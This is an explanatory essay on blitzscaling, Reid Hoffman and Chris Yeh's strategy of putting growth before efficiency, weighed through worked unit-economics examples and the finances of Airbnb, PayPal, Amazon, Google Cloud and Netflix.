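# Blitzscaling: the case for and against putting growth before profit in technology companies

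## What blitzscaling is and when its authors recommend it

Blitzscaling is a strategy of putting fast growth ahead of efficiency while it is still uncertain whether the business will work. The company hires staff, opens offices and signs up customers faster than it can do so cheaply, usually covering the losses with investors' money. It accepts the losses because it expects that whichever company in its market reaches large scale first will keep its lead and earn the money back later. Supporters credit the strategy with the success of companies such as Airbnb. Critics argue that it wastes capital, rewards recklessness and shifts some of its costs onto workers, rivals and the public.

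The term comes from Reid Hoffman, an early executive of the payment company PayPal and a co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn. He is also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm, which invests in young private companies in exchange for shares and expects most of its return from a few large successes. In the autumn of 2015 he began teaching a Stanford computer science class called Technology-Enabled Blitzscaling with John Lilly, Allen Blue and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh, according to Tim Sullivan's interview with him for the Harvard Business Review (2016). *Blitzscaling* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2018), the book that followed, defines the strategy as extremely rapid growth that puts "speed over efficiency in an environment of uncertainty". Hoffman and Yeh took the name from the blitzkrieg, in which armies advanced faster than their supply lines could follow and risked disaster for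 the sake of surprise.

### Four kinds of growth

Many companies grow fast without blitzscaling. Hoffman and Yeh distinguish four kinds of growth by whether a company puts speed or efficiency first and whether it yet knows that its business works.

| | Still uncertain whether the business works | Fairly certain that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Classic start-up growth | Classic scale-up growth |
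| Speed first | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

In classic start-up growth, a young company spends carefully while it looks for product-market fit, meaning evidence from usage, repeat purchases and sales that its product meets a strong demand. In classic scale-up growth, an established company funds only projects whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital. Fastscaling and blitzscaling companies both overspend. A fastscaling company knows roughly what its money will buy, so banks and shareholders will often finance it, while a blitzscaling company commits the money before it knows this.

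Large losses alone do not make a company a blitzscaler. If a firm has measured what a new customer costs and brings in, and borrows heavily to win more of them, it is fastscaling.

Hoffman and Yeh expect a company to go through several of these kinds of growth in turn, starting with careful start-up growth, then blitzscaling once the product has caught on, then fastscaling, and finally the efficient growth of an industry leader. A large company may go through the cycle again with a new product. In 2010 the Chinese company Tencent had 650 million monthly users on QQ, a desktop messaging service that had stopped growing. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, approved a smartphone messenger on the night an employee proposed it, although it was likely to draw users away from QQ and threatened Tencent's share of mobile carriers' text-message fees. Ten people built the new service, WeChat, in two months,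 and it had 100 million users sixteen months after the proposal. Tencent could pay for this out of its own revenue, whereas a start-up must persuade investors to fund a gamble.

### Why the first company to reach scale might keep its lead

The case for growing fast rests on first-scaler advantage, the lasting lead said to go to the first company to reach large scale. This differs from being first to enter the market, since an early entrant may stay small and lose to a later one that grows faster.

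*The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) describes the advantage as a loop. When a company outgrows its rivals, people in the industry come to see it as the leader. Skilled people then want to work there, because they get a market salary and shares that may become valuable, at much less risk than in a new firm. Better staff build better products, which bring in more customers. Investors also treat the company's size as evidence that the business works and put in more money, which pays for further growth.

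In many markets, customers also attract more customers through a network effect, in which the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Each additional Airbnb host gives guests slightly more choice, and each additional guest brings hosts slightly more business. A new competitor with a better website but few hosts therefore has little to offer either group.

Hoffman and Yeh illustrate the loop in talent by comparing Twitter with the blogging service Tumblr. Both grew remarkably fast, but Twitter could recruit Dick Costolo, an executive who had been through rapid growth at Google, while Tumblr, in New York, found few such people nearby. Twitter's market value peaked at nearly $37 billion, and Yahoo bought Tumblr for about $1 billion. Hoffman and Yeh concede that luck may explain some of the gap, but comparing two companies is not enough to determine how much.

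The loops also differ in how long they are likely to last. Employees and investors follow a company's reputation and can leave when it fades, while a network effect gives customers a reason to stay even if the company runs into trouble. In their article *WeWork* (2019), Hoffman and Yeh call network effects, or some comparable barrier, the defining factor of a winner-take-most market, where one or two companies end up with most of the customers and profit. Without such a barrier, they write, the high cost of blitzscaling is hard to justify.

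### Airbnb and Wimdu

Hoffman and Yeh open their book with Airbnb, the website where people rent out rooms and homes. In early 2011 Airbnb had raised $7 million and had forty employees and one office, in San Francisco. That March Oliver, Marc and Alexander Samwer, three German brothers who had made a fortune copying American internet companies in Europe, launched a near-copy called Wimdu. Within weeks Wimdu had $90 million, four hundred employees and twenty offices across Europe.

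The Samwers offered to sell Wimdu for a 25 percent stake in Airbnb. A year earlier, the discount-coupon company Groupon had given up about a tenth of its value to buy the brothers' copy of its business. Its chief executive, Andrew Mason, warned Airbnb's Brian Chesky that the Samwers were "probably going to kill you". Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Airbnb, advised Chesky to refuse. He thought merging two companies with different cultures would slow Airbnb down, and that Airbnb's existing network effects would let it win.

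Chesky refused, and Airbnb raised another $112 million and bought Accoleo, a smaller German imitator. By the spring of 2012 it had opened nine international offices, including ones in London and São Paulo. Airbnb's bookings grew tenfold in a little over a year, and Wimdu closed in 2018.

The story is weaker evidence for speed than it first appears, because Wimdu was blitzscaling too. Wimdu lost despite having nearly thirteen times Airbnb's capital and ten times its staff. Airbnb had a head start in hosts and guests, which money could not quickly reproduce, and after its new funding round it had also raised more capital than Wimdu. The episode fits the claim that an established network is worth defending at great cost, but it doesn't show whether Airbnb would have lost Europe if it had expanded at half the pace.

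### Which markets qualify

Hoffman and Yeh recommend blitzscaling only to some companies. They list four growth factors, which are features of a business that favour the strategy, and two growth limiters, which can make it fail. They give the list, with examples, in Quartz's *The pioneers of Silicon Valley’s fast culture on how to grow quickly* (2019), a reply to a critic, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly.

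The market has to be large enough for the potential returns to justify the risk. Brightmail, which sold spam filters to internet providers, had good distribution and decent margins, but it had no reason to blitzscale because there were only so many providers to sell to. It grew at an ordinary pace and sold for $370 million in 2004, which was a good result.

Distribution is how a company gets its product to customers. Dropbox, a file-sharing service, cheaply gained millions of users through a marketing campaign that its users spread. Hoffman told the investor James Currier that a good product with great distribution almost always beats a great product with poor distribution (Currier, *Reid Hoffman’s Playbook for Growth and Network Effects*).

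The business also needs a high gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. The money left over pays for growth and, eventually, returns to investors. A company may start with a low margin, but *Blitzscaling* says it must have a reasonable hypothesis about how to reach a high one.

The last growth factor is network effects. LinkedIn had several. Members made the site more useful to one another, and a larger membership attracted employers, who in turn made membership more valuable. The authors accept substitutes that last as long, such as the 99-year leases on mineral rights that drilling companies secured during the shale oil boom.

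One limiter is a lack of product-market fit, which means that customers try the product and leave. Hoffman and Yeh cite Groupon, which grew very quickly but could not keep its customers. The other is an organisation that cannot grow with its sales. Around 1990 the software company Oracle focused so heavily on selling that its technology and financial management fell behind, and it nearly went bankrupt.

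Low prices make product-market fit harder to judge. If customers use a product because the company sells it for less than it costs to provide, usage figures are poor evidence of demand at a price that would sustain the company. Hoffman and Yeh raise this problem when they ask whether customers would like WeWork's offices as much at twice the rent. They write that subsidies make sense only as a temporary measure on the way to a profitable business.

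### How growth can deepen losses and still pay

Whether rapid growth leads to such a business depends on the company's unit economics, which are the revenue and costs of a single customer or sale, excluding fixed costs.

Suppose a company spends $300 on advertising and discounts to win a customer, who then brings in $10 a month, after the cost of serving them, for 60 months. That comes to $600. The company recovers its $300 at the end of month 30 and finishes $300 ahead, leaving aside rent, salaries and interest.

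If the company wins 1,000 such customers every month, it spends $300,000 and takes in $10,000 in the first month, a loss of $290,000. Its losses add up to $4.35 million before it makes its first monthly profit in month 31. If it wins 2,000 customers a month instead, both the early losses and the later profits double.

The accounts look worse still when growth accelerates. If the company wins 1,000 customers in the first month and 10 percent more each month after that, it loses $290,000 in month 1, about $640,000 in month 12 and about $1.8 million in month 24. An outsider reading the accounts would see losses rising as the business grows, although each customer will repay twice what it cost to win them.

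If the other numbers stay the same but each customer costs $2 a month more to serve than they pay, the company loses $120 on each customer over 60 months, on top of the $300 it spent to win them. Adding customers then only increases the total loss.

| Monthly result per customer | New customers a month | Month 1 | Month 30 | Month 60 | Total over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$10 | 1,000 | −$290,000 | $0 | +$300,000 | +$0.3 million |
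| +$10 | 2,000 | −$580,000 | $0 | +$600,000 | +$0.6 million |
| −$2 | 1,000 | −$302,000 | −$360,000 | −$420,000 | −$21.7 million |
| −$2 | 2,000 | −$604,000 | −$720,000 | −$840,000 | −$43.3 million |

In the first month the two businesses lose almost the same amount, $290,000 and $302,000. This is why a company's total loss is a poor guide to its prospects.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a real case of the bad kind in *How to think about AI company finances*. In 2017 the start-up MoviePass began selling a subscription that let people see a film every day for $9.95 a month, while it paid cinemas full price for the tickets. In the first half of 2018 it took in $121 million and spent $313 million on providing the service, a gross margin of minus 159 percent. Its chief executive pointed out that Amazon had lost billions too, but Amazon's losses came from expansion. Amazon generally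 sold goods for more than it paid for them, and its gross margin was 21 percent in 2001.

A company can earn back early losses in three ways, which an example helps to distinguish. If a customer pays $8 a month and costs $10 to serve, the company loses $2 a month. To recover $300 over 60 months, it needs a $5 monthly profit on the customer instead.

One way is for customers to stay, which works only if each month already brings in more than it costs. The $10 customer repays the $300 after 30 months, so the company loses $100 if they leave after 20. The company loses more on the $2 customer the longer they stay.

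Another is for unit costs to fall, which in the example would have to drop from $10 to $3. Economies of scale, where each customer costs less to serve as the number of customers grows, can do this for software because one more copy costs almost nothing. They do much less for a business that must rent, furnish and clean a space for each new customer.

The third way back to profit is the power to raise prices, here from $8 to $15. Customers will accept this only if they have no good alternative, so it depends on network effects or other barriers to competition. This is also the route that interests competition authorities, since a company that sells below cost until its rivals are gone and then raises prices may be breaking the law.

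### PayPal

PayPal, which launched its service in October 1999, used all three. People could send money free to anyone with an email address. Many paid by credit card, and PayPal covered the card fees. O’Reilly's *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley’s favorite growth strategy* (2019), the article to which Hoffman and Yeh were replying, gives Hoffman's account of the year 2000. The company was growing 5 percent a day and paying a 3 percent card fee on each transaction. Hoffman told Peter Thiel, PayPal's co-founder, that they would lose money more slowly if they threw stacks of hundred-dollar bills off the office roof.

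The registration statement for PayPal's initial public offering supports his account (PayPal, 2002). The company reported $35,000 in transaction fees for the second quarter of 2000. Processing payments cost it $6.2 million that quarter, and it set aside another $2.6 million for fraud and other transaction losses.

PayPal had no settled plan for fixing this. David Sacks, an executive there at the time, recalls in *In PayPal’s Early Days, We Lost Money on Every Transaction* (2020) that the founders never expected people to pay for the basic service and hoped to sell them a better financial account later. When the dot-com crash came and money began to run out, the company imposed fees, and almost all its users stayed.

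PayPal's average fee on payments to business accounts rose from 2.1 percent in 2000 to 3.1 percent in the third quarter of 2001, and the company reported "no noticeable decline in volume". Meanwhile, processing costs fell from about 2.5 percent of all payments in the second quarter of 2000 to 1.3 percent in the third quarter of 2001. O'Reilly attributes the saving to PayPal persuading most customers to pay by bank transfer, which costs far less than a card payment. Much of the saving therefore came from a change in how people paid, and PayPal's size may have contributed little.

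PayPal's accounts also show why it is important to distinguish an operating loss from cash burn. An operating loss is the amount by which running costs exceed revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash burn is the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash receipts. In the third quarter of 2001 PayPal had an operating loss of $33.1 million, but $31.2 million of that was accounting charges for an earlier merger and for shares and options given to staff, which used no cash that quarter.

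Sacks remembers the company going from heavy losses to nearly breaking even on cash within six months. Judging by the quarterly figures, it probably took closer to a year. Excluding the same two accounting charges, the net loss was about $36.7 million in the third quarter of 2000 and $1.2 million in the third quarter of 2001.

PayPal had net losses of $264.7 million from its founding to September 2001, almost half of them non-cash charges. It made its first quarterly profit in 2002, according to an Associated Press report of July 2002. That year eBay agreed to buy it for $1.5 billion, so investors did well. eBay had held a majority stake in a competing payment service, but its buyers and sellers had kept using PayPal.

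Merchants and other users bore some of the burden. Merchants ended up paying for a service that had been free. Hoffman told Fortune (Marinova (2018), in *Hey Reid Hoffman, What Is Blitzscaling?*) that complaints to customer service grew exponentially. PayPal let them pile up for a time because it thought users needed the service too much to leave.

The case shows that a company can start with terrible unit economics and repair them, but it is weak evidence of how often companies do so. O'Reilly notes that hundreds or thousands of other internet companies of the period never found a way to make money, and he calls blitzscaling survivorship bias, a lesson drawn only from the companies that succeeded.

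### When to hold back and when to stop

In Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019), Hoffman names three things to check before starting. The company should have or expect competitors, because without them it does better to be efficient. It must be able to raise a lot of money on acceptable terms. And it needs enough product-market fit for the extra money to make it grow quickly. Schreiber quotes John Lilly, who taught the Stanford class with Hoffman, advising against the strategy where another company has already reached scale or the market offers no lasting advantage to whoever gets there. In a chapter on responsible blitzscaling, Hoffman and Yeh also rule out risks of serious harm to individuals or to systems on which society depends.

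Many founders have to decide whether to blitzscale when a competitor starts buying customers at a loss. Adalberto Flores, who runs the Mexican online lender Kueski, raised this problem with Hoffman in *When not to blitzscale*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale. Hoffman advised examining the competitor's theory of how it will eventually make money. A founder who finds the theory 50 percent believable should probably respond. At 5 or 10 percent, watching the competitor may be enough.

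O'Reilly disagrees with Hoffman and Yeh about where winner-take-most markets come from. Hoffman and Yeh hold that blitzscaling is a response to such markets and cannot create them. They note that Netscape and then Microsoft led in web servers, the programs that deliver web pages, but neither could keep its lead. O'Reilly thinks that investors' money can determine which companies dominate a market before customers do. In ride-hailing, he argues, it produced two dominant companies before either had shown that it could make a profit. If he is right, Hoffman and Yeh's checklist is incomplete, because it takes as given a concentration that enough capital can create. The web server example is a fair objection to his view, but only for markets where customers can switch easily.

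The checklist is also hard to apply in advance. Marinova asked Hoffman how a founder can tell blitzscaling from merely burning cash. He said a founder should try to work out whether the unit economics will eventually work, and that the simplest measure of being on track is whether investors will still put up money or revenue can fund the growth. Investors' willingness to keep funding a company is weak evidence because, by the authors' own account, investors take a company's size as a sign of success, and the company used investors' money to reach that size. Hoffman admitted that "you only fully know once you get close to the destination".

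Blitzscaling is meant to be temporary. In a video lesson, *When to stop blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh say a company should stop when it has run out of market, as Amazon nearly has in books, or when speed no longer matters. They think Twitter missed the second signal and kept hiring after its user numbers stopped growing. On *Masters of Scale*, Hoffman said a company should turn to efficiency once no competitor could catch it by blitzscaling.

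The book also gives four warning signs, listed in Shortform's *PDF Summary*: growth that slows relative to the market and competitors, worsening unit economics, falling output per employee, and rising management overhead. A growing total loss is not one of them. In the worked example, the company that wins 10 percent more customers every month loses more money each month while its unit economics stay the same. But if the cost of winning a customer rose from $300 to $700, it would lose $100 on each new customer, and further growth would permanently add to its losses.

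## Amazon: reinvested cash in retail and cloud computing

Hoffman and Yeh call Amazon "a prime example of blitzscaling", and the chief executive of MoviePass cited it to defend his own company's losses. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, opened its online bookshop in July 1995 and took the company public in May 1997. It lost money for years as it grew. Today it makes more operating profit from cloud computing than from all its other businesses combined. Whether Amazon is a good precedent depends on what it spent money on while it was making losses and where that money came from.

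### Growth and losses, 1996 to 2001

Hoffman and Yeh report that Amazon grew from 151 employees and $5.1 million in revenue in 1996 to 7,600 employees and $1.64 billion in 1999, a 322-fold rise in revenue. Their 1996 revenue figure is wrong. According to Amazon's *1999 Annual Report*, sales were $511,000 in 1995 and $15.7 million in 1996, so revenue grew about 104-fold from 1996 to 1999. Publishers Weekly (2000) supports their 1999 staff figure, giving 7,600 employees at the end of that year, up from 2,100 a year earlier.

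In his first letter to shareholders, for 1997, Bezos wrote that Amazon would invest for market leadership even where this hurt short-term profit: "we choose to prioritize growth because we believe that scale is central". Losses then grew along with sales.

| Year | Sales | Gross margin | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $610 million | 22% | $109 million | $125 million | +$31 million |
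| 1999 | $1,640 million | 18% | $606 million | $720 million | −$91 million |
| 2000 | $2,762 million | 24% | $864 million | $1,411 million | −$130 million |
| 2001 | $3,122 million | 26% | $412 million | $567 million | −$120 million |

By the end of 2001 Amazon had lost about $2.86 billion since its founding. Its first profitable quarter was the last one of that year, with net income of $5 million. In its *2001 Annual Report*, Amazon warned investors not to read much into this, because it would have made a loss without a currency gain on bonds it had sold in euros. A better sign was its operating result before restructuring, share-based pay and the cost of past acquisitions, which rose from a $60 million loss in the fourth quarter of 2000 to a $59 million profit a year later.

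### What the losses paid for

Amazon's net losses between 1999 and 2001 totalled $2.7 billion, but only about $714 million, roughly a quarter, came from running the business. Amortisation, an accounting charge that spreads the price of acquired companies over several years, made up $718 million. Amazon's share of the losses of start-ups in which it had bought stakes added $412 million, and a further $390 million was mostly restructuring and write-downs. Most of the rest was interest and falls in the value of other investments.

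Many of Amazon's stakes in other internet companies were worthless within two years. Amazon put $60 million into Kozmo.com, a delivery company that announced its closure in April 2001, and recovered none of it. A good part of Amazon's losses therefore came from these investments rather than from spending to make its own shop cheaper or better.

Amazon's shop had sound unit economics. The company's gross margin in 2001 was 26 percent by its own accounts, higher than the 21 percent Lee gives. The 26 percent figure leaves out the cost of storing and packing orders, which Amazon counts separately. After subtracting that cost, Amazon kept about $3 of every $100 of sales in 1999, $9 in 2000 and $14 in 2001. This money went towards advertising, technology and head office costs, but did not cover them in any of the three years.

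Amazon put speed ahead of efficiency in 1999, when it expanded its warehouse space from about 300,000 square feet to over 5 million in less than twelve months. The expansion let it ship more than 99 percent of its holiday orders in time, but it had stocked the warehouses badly. It often had to send one order in several parcels, and it took $39 million in inventory charges in the fourth quarter. In January 2001 it closed a warehouse in Georgia while still paying the lease.

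By then Bezos had changed course. He later described four years of single-minded focus on growth, then almost two years spent almost entirely on cutting costs. Amazon's running costs, apart from goods and shipping, fell from 39 percent of sales in 1999 to 35 percent in 2000 and 27 percent in 2001. Economies of scale explain about half of the 2001 improvement, and cost-cutting explains the rest. Sales rose 13 percent that year, which would have lowered these costs to 31 percent of sales if Amazon had held them at their 2000 level, but it also cut them by 13 percent.

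### Growing on suppliers' money

From 1995 to 1999, Amazon had net losses of $882 million, but its operations used only $62 million in cash. Charges that use no cash explain part of the gap. Payment timing explains another part, because customers pay Amazon when they order and Amazon pays its suppliers later.

Suppose a retailer buys goods for $80 and sells them for $100. It spends another $22 on staff, packing and advertising, so it loses $2 on every $100 of sales. Customers pay at once, and the retailer pays suppliers a month later. Last month it sold $100,000 of goods, so this month it must pay suppliers $80,000.

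| Sales this month | Received from customers | Paid to suppliers | Other costs | Reported loss | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | $110,000 | $80,000 | $24,200 | $2,200 | +$5,800 |
| Unchanged | $100,000 | $80,000 | $22,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Down 10% | $90,000 | $80,000 | $19,800 | $1,800 | −$9,800 |

The growing retailer reports the largest loss, but it is the only one whose bank balance rises. By the end of the month it owes suppliers $88,000 instead of $80,000, and the extra $8,000 more than covers its loss. If other costs were $20 per sale instead of $22, it would break even and could spend the whole $8,000 on new warehouses without borrowing.

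Amazon lost $3.0 million in the first quarter of 1997, before its IPO, according to its *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997). Its operations still brought in $1.2 million of cash because the amount it owed suppliers and other creditors rose by $4.6 million.

Accounting rules widen the gap between cash and profit. A company spreads the cost of a warehouse over many years, but it must count most spending on advertising and new products as an expense immediately. So a company that reinvests heavily in advertising and new products reports little profit even if its existing business is healthy. Hoffman and Yeh note that Amazon's operations generated more than $16 billion of cash in 2016, and that the company invested $10 billion of this and used $4 billion to pay down debt.

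Supplier credit is a loan, and it shrinks when sales fall. Amazon faced this problem every winter, when it had to pay for the goods it had sold at Christmas. Its operations used $407 million in cash in the first quarter of 2001 and generated $349 million in the fourth.

Suppliers' credit could not pay for the whole expansion. In 1999 Amazon spent $287 million on buildings and equipment and $370 million on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. It raised the money by selling bonds: $326 million in May 1998, $1.25 billion in February 1999 and €690 million (about $681 million) in February 2000. The last two issues were convertible into Amazon shares, so their buyers were betting partly on the share price.

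The last sale, of euro bonds, was well timed. Amazon's shares reached $91.50 in the first quarter of 2000 and fell below $6 in the third quarter of 2001, after the dot-com crash. Without the bonds, and with the same spending, Amazon would have started 2001 with about $420 million in cash and securities, and its operations used $407 million in the first quarter. It could have cut costs sooner, but a company that needed to raise the same money a year later might well have failed.

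State governments bore part of the cost, because Amazon collected U.S. sales tax only on orders shipped to Washington, its home state. Amazon warned investors that having to collect the tax elsewhere could make it harder to compete with traditional retailers, which already charged sales tax.

### The price war with Diapers.com

Amazon's retail margins were positive overall, but it sometimes sold particular products at a loss. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the best-known example in her 2017 article *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. In 2009, Amazon expressed interest in buying Quidsi, the fast-growing company that owned Diapers.com, but Quidsi's founders declined. Amazon soon cut its prices for diapers and other baby products by up to 30 percent. When Quidsi's managers changed their prices, they saw Amazon's pricing software respond immediately.

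In September 2010 Amazon launched a programme called Amazon Mom, which gave parents a year of free two-day shipping and a further discount on regular diaper deliveries. Quidsi's managers estimated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi's growth slowed and it struggled to raise more money. Walmart was also interested in buying the company, but its owners sold it to Amazon that November for about $540 million. A year later Amazon closed the programme to new members and then offered smaller discounts.

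The $100 million figure is a rival's estimate, but Amazon could have afforded such a loss, since its 2010 operating income was $1.4 billion. Khan argues that Amazon's investors allowed it to take losses that a younger company could not match. In this case, Amazon's size let it outlast a competitor, whether or not Amazon had lower costs.

It is less clear whether Amazon earned the money back. American courts ask whether a company accused of predatory pricing could expect to recoup its losses by charging high prices later. Khan points to the reduced discounts and argues that Amazon could also recover the money on other products, but she doesn't measure how much it recovered. Amazon shut Quidsi down in 2017, saying it had failed to make the business profitable. The purchase removed a competitor but seems to have been a poor investment.

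### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, became Amazon's largest source of operating profit. It has much stronger economies of scale than a shop. A cloud provider must pay for data centres, networks and software before it has many customers, but each extra customer then adds little cost until the provider runs out of capacity. A large provider also wastes less capacity, because its customers are busy at different times and can share the same machines.

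Lower prices attract more use, which spreads fixed costs further and allows another price cut. Bezos described this cycle in Amazon's retail business in his letter for 2001, and Amazon repeated it in cloud computing. In March 2014, Google cut its cloud prices, by about a third for computing. The next day Amazon announced its 42nd price reduction, which made its main storage service 51 percent cheaper on average.

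These cuts are weaker evidence of selling at a loss than the price war over diapers, because the cost of computing hardware was also falling. AWS was already profitable when Amazon first published separate results for it, in April 2015. It had grown for nine years on money from the rest of the company, much as Tencent's revenue had paid for WeChat.

AWS made 57 percent of Amazon's operating profit in 2025. Amazon reported $45.6 billion for AWS, $29.6 billion for the North American segment and $4.7 billion for the international segment. AWS's operating profit was $16.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $10.2 billion a year earlier, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026). Operating profit is a better guide here than net income, which in that quarter included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from Amazon's stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

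The cloud business cannot yet stop investing. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $148.5 billion of cash in the twelve months to March 2026, of which only $1.2 billion was left after spending on property and equipment. As in the 1990s, Amazon is putting nearly all the cash it generates into expansion, but it now has large operating profits.

### Google Cloud, a late follower

Google's cloud business survived a late start, which suggests that first-scaler advantage was not decisive in cloud computing. Google opened its main rival to Amazon's computing service to all customers in December 2013, more than seven years after Amazon had begun offering its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported operating losses for Google Cloud of $4.3 billion in 2018, $4.6 billion in 2019 and $5.6 billion in 2020, which its search advertising business covered.

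Google Cloud made its first quarterly operating profit, $191 million, at the start of 2023. It was helped by an accounting change, as Alphabet had just begun to spread the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which lowered its yearly expenses. That change is too small to explain the later profits, which reached almost $14 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $59 billion. Growing demand for AI computing contributed to the increase.

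AWS still led Google Cloud in 2025, making more than three times as much profit. It kept about 35 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, against about 24 cents at Google Cloud. The comparison is rough because Google Cloud's figures also include office software such as Gmail for businesses.

Amazon's early lead brought it years of profits that Google did not have, but it did not keep Google out of the market. Google could afford to lose more than $14 billion in three years while it caught up, and very few companies can. An independent start-up that entered when Google did would probably have run out of money before catching up. In a market like this, reaching scale early protects a company against small competitors much better than against rich ones.

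### Did Amazon blitzscale?

O'Reilly argues that Amazon, like Google and Microsoft, "scaled sustainably" instead of blitzscaling. He says it raised only $108 million in venture capital before its IPO and had positive cash flow long before then. In a later article, *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024), he adds that Amazon funded itself with debt supported by unprecedented free cash flow, the cash left after investment in property and equipment.

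O'Reilly is right that Amazon took little venture capital, and he even overstates the amount. By March 1997 it had raised only about $10.2 million from private share sales. But its operations used cash in both 1995 and 1996, and it did not report a full year of positive operating cash flow until after its IPO. It borrowed the most in 1999 and 2000, when its operations were using cash and its free cash flow was even lower, so lenders were counting on cash that Amazon had not yet earned. O'Reilly's account fits the later company much better, and he concedes that Amazon is arguably an exception to his argument.

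Amazon clearly put speed first in 1999. Hoffman and Yeh's definition of blitzscaling also requires uncertainty, which varied by product. Amazon's US book business made an operating profit in the last quarter of that year, before acquisition charges, so adding book customers was closer to fastscaling. Amazon was also opening shops for toys, electronics, software and home improvement, which had no record of profit. These shops and its stakes in other start-ups were blitzscaling, and they accounted for some of its worst losses.

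Amazon's early rush to grow had some lasting results. In its IPO filing, Amazon named the bookseller Borders as a competitor that planned to devote substantial resources to selling online. By 2001 Amazon was running Borders' website, and it had similar arrangements with the toy retailer Toys "R" Us and the British bookseller Waterstones. These established retailers chose to use Amazon's system rather than build their own, which is good evidence that its early scale had some value.

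It is less clear how much of the spending Amazon needed to reach this position. It could have done so without its stake in Kozmo.com, and possibly with fewer warehouses. Amazon also had advantages that a blitzscaling start-up may lack. It earned a margin on its sales, its suppliers financed part of its growth, and it sold its last large bond issue just before the crash.

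## Netflix: borrowing to build a streaming catalogue

Netflix began as a DVD rental service and started streaming in 2007. It often pays for a series long before anyone can watch it, whereas Amazon collected money from customers before it paid its suppliers. Netflix reported a profit every year from 2015 to 2019, $3.9 billion in total, but its free cash flow over those years was minus $10.9 billion. It borrowed to cover the shortfall.

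### Why profit and cash diverged

Netflix records the cost of a series as an asset, then counts it as an expense over the years in which it expects people to watch, rather than when it pays. On average, more than 90 percent of a title's cost becomes an expense within four years of its launch, according to Netflix's *Overview of Content Accounting* (2026). The largest charges come first, because viewing is heaviest when a title is new.

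Suppose a company pays $400 million upfront for a series that brings in $200 million of subscriptions in its first year, then $150 million, $100 million and $50 million. The company spreads the cost over the four years in proportion to this revenue, recording expenses of $160 million, $120 million, $80 million and $40 million. It reports a profit of $40 million in the first year, although its bank balance falls by $200 million. Over the four years, its total profit and its net cash gain are both $100 million.

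The gap lasts longer if the company keeps making more series. The table shows a company that makes one series in its first year, two in its second, three in its third and four in every year after that (amounts in millions of dollars).

| Year | Series made | Paid for series | Charged as expense | Profit | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 160 | +40 | −200 |
| 2 | 2 | 800 | 440 | +110 | −250 |
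| 3 | 3 | 1,200 | 800 | +200 | −200 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 | +300 | −100 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,600 | 1,440 | +360 | +200 |
| 6 | 4 | 1,600 | 1,560 | +390 | +350 |
| 7 | 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | +400 | +400 |

By the end of year 4 the company has reported $650 million of profit but needs $750 million of outside money. Once it stops expanding, its cash flow catches up with its profit. Until then it depends on lenders, and its profits depend on a forecast of how long people will watch each series. If people stopped watching each series after one year, the company should have counted the whole $400 million as an expense at once and reported losses.

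### Sixteen billion dollars of debt

Netflix's real accounts look much like the example. The table combines figures from its annual reports with the content figures in Finboard's *NETFLIX INC*, a summary of its accounts. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Net income | Content expense | Cash paid for content | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| 2016 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | −1.7 |
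| 2017 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.9 | −2.0 |
| 2018 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 12.0 | −3.0 |
| 2019 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 14.6 | −3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 12.5 | +1.9 |
| 2021 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 17.5 | −0.2 |
| 2022 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 16.7 | +1.6 |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.1 | +6.9 |
| 2024 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 17.0 | +6.9 |
| 2025 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 17.7 | +9.5 |

In 2019 Netflix's free cash flow was $5.1 billion below its net income. The whole gap was due to content, for which Netflix paid $5.4 billion more than it charged as an expense.

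Netflix's debt grew from $0.9 billion at the end of 2014 to $14.8 billion at the end of 2019 and $16.3 billion a year later. Quartz noted that most of it was in junk bonds, which pay high interest because rating agencies see a substantial risk of default. Fortune (2019) reported that Netflix owed more than Tesla or Uber, and warned that if its growth faltered, it would keep pushing back the date when it could fund itself.

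Lenders had some reason to expect that Netflix could repay them. Its operating income in 2019 was $2.6 billion, about four times its interest bill, and it added around 28 million paying members in both 2018 and 2019. By Hoffman and Yeh's definitions, its American business was closer to fastscaling than to blitzscaling, because Netflix already knew what Americans would pay. It took a bigger risk abroad, where it launched in more than 130 countries at once in January 2016.

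The main danger was that Netflix could not cut its spending quickly. At the end of 2020 it had committed to spend $19.2 billion on content, some of it on programmes not yet finished. Netflix warned in its annual report for that year that a downturn could force it to borrow at a bad time.

### The turn to positive cash flow

Netflix's free cash flow turned positive in 2020 partly because of the pandemic, which brought the company a record 36.6 million new members and stopped filming. Payments for content fell by $2.1 billion. If they had stayed at the 2019 level, free cash flow would have been slightly negative, as it was in 2021 when production resumed.

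Even so, in January 2021 Netflix told shareholders that it no longer needed outside money for day-to-day operations. Its shares rose nearly 13 percent, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The forecast proved right, and free cash flow has been positive every year since 2022, although a writers' strike that halted production helped raise the 2023 figure. In 2024 and 2025 combined, Netflix generated $16.4 billion in free cash flow after interest, more than its total shortfall from 2015 to 2019.

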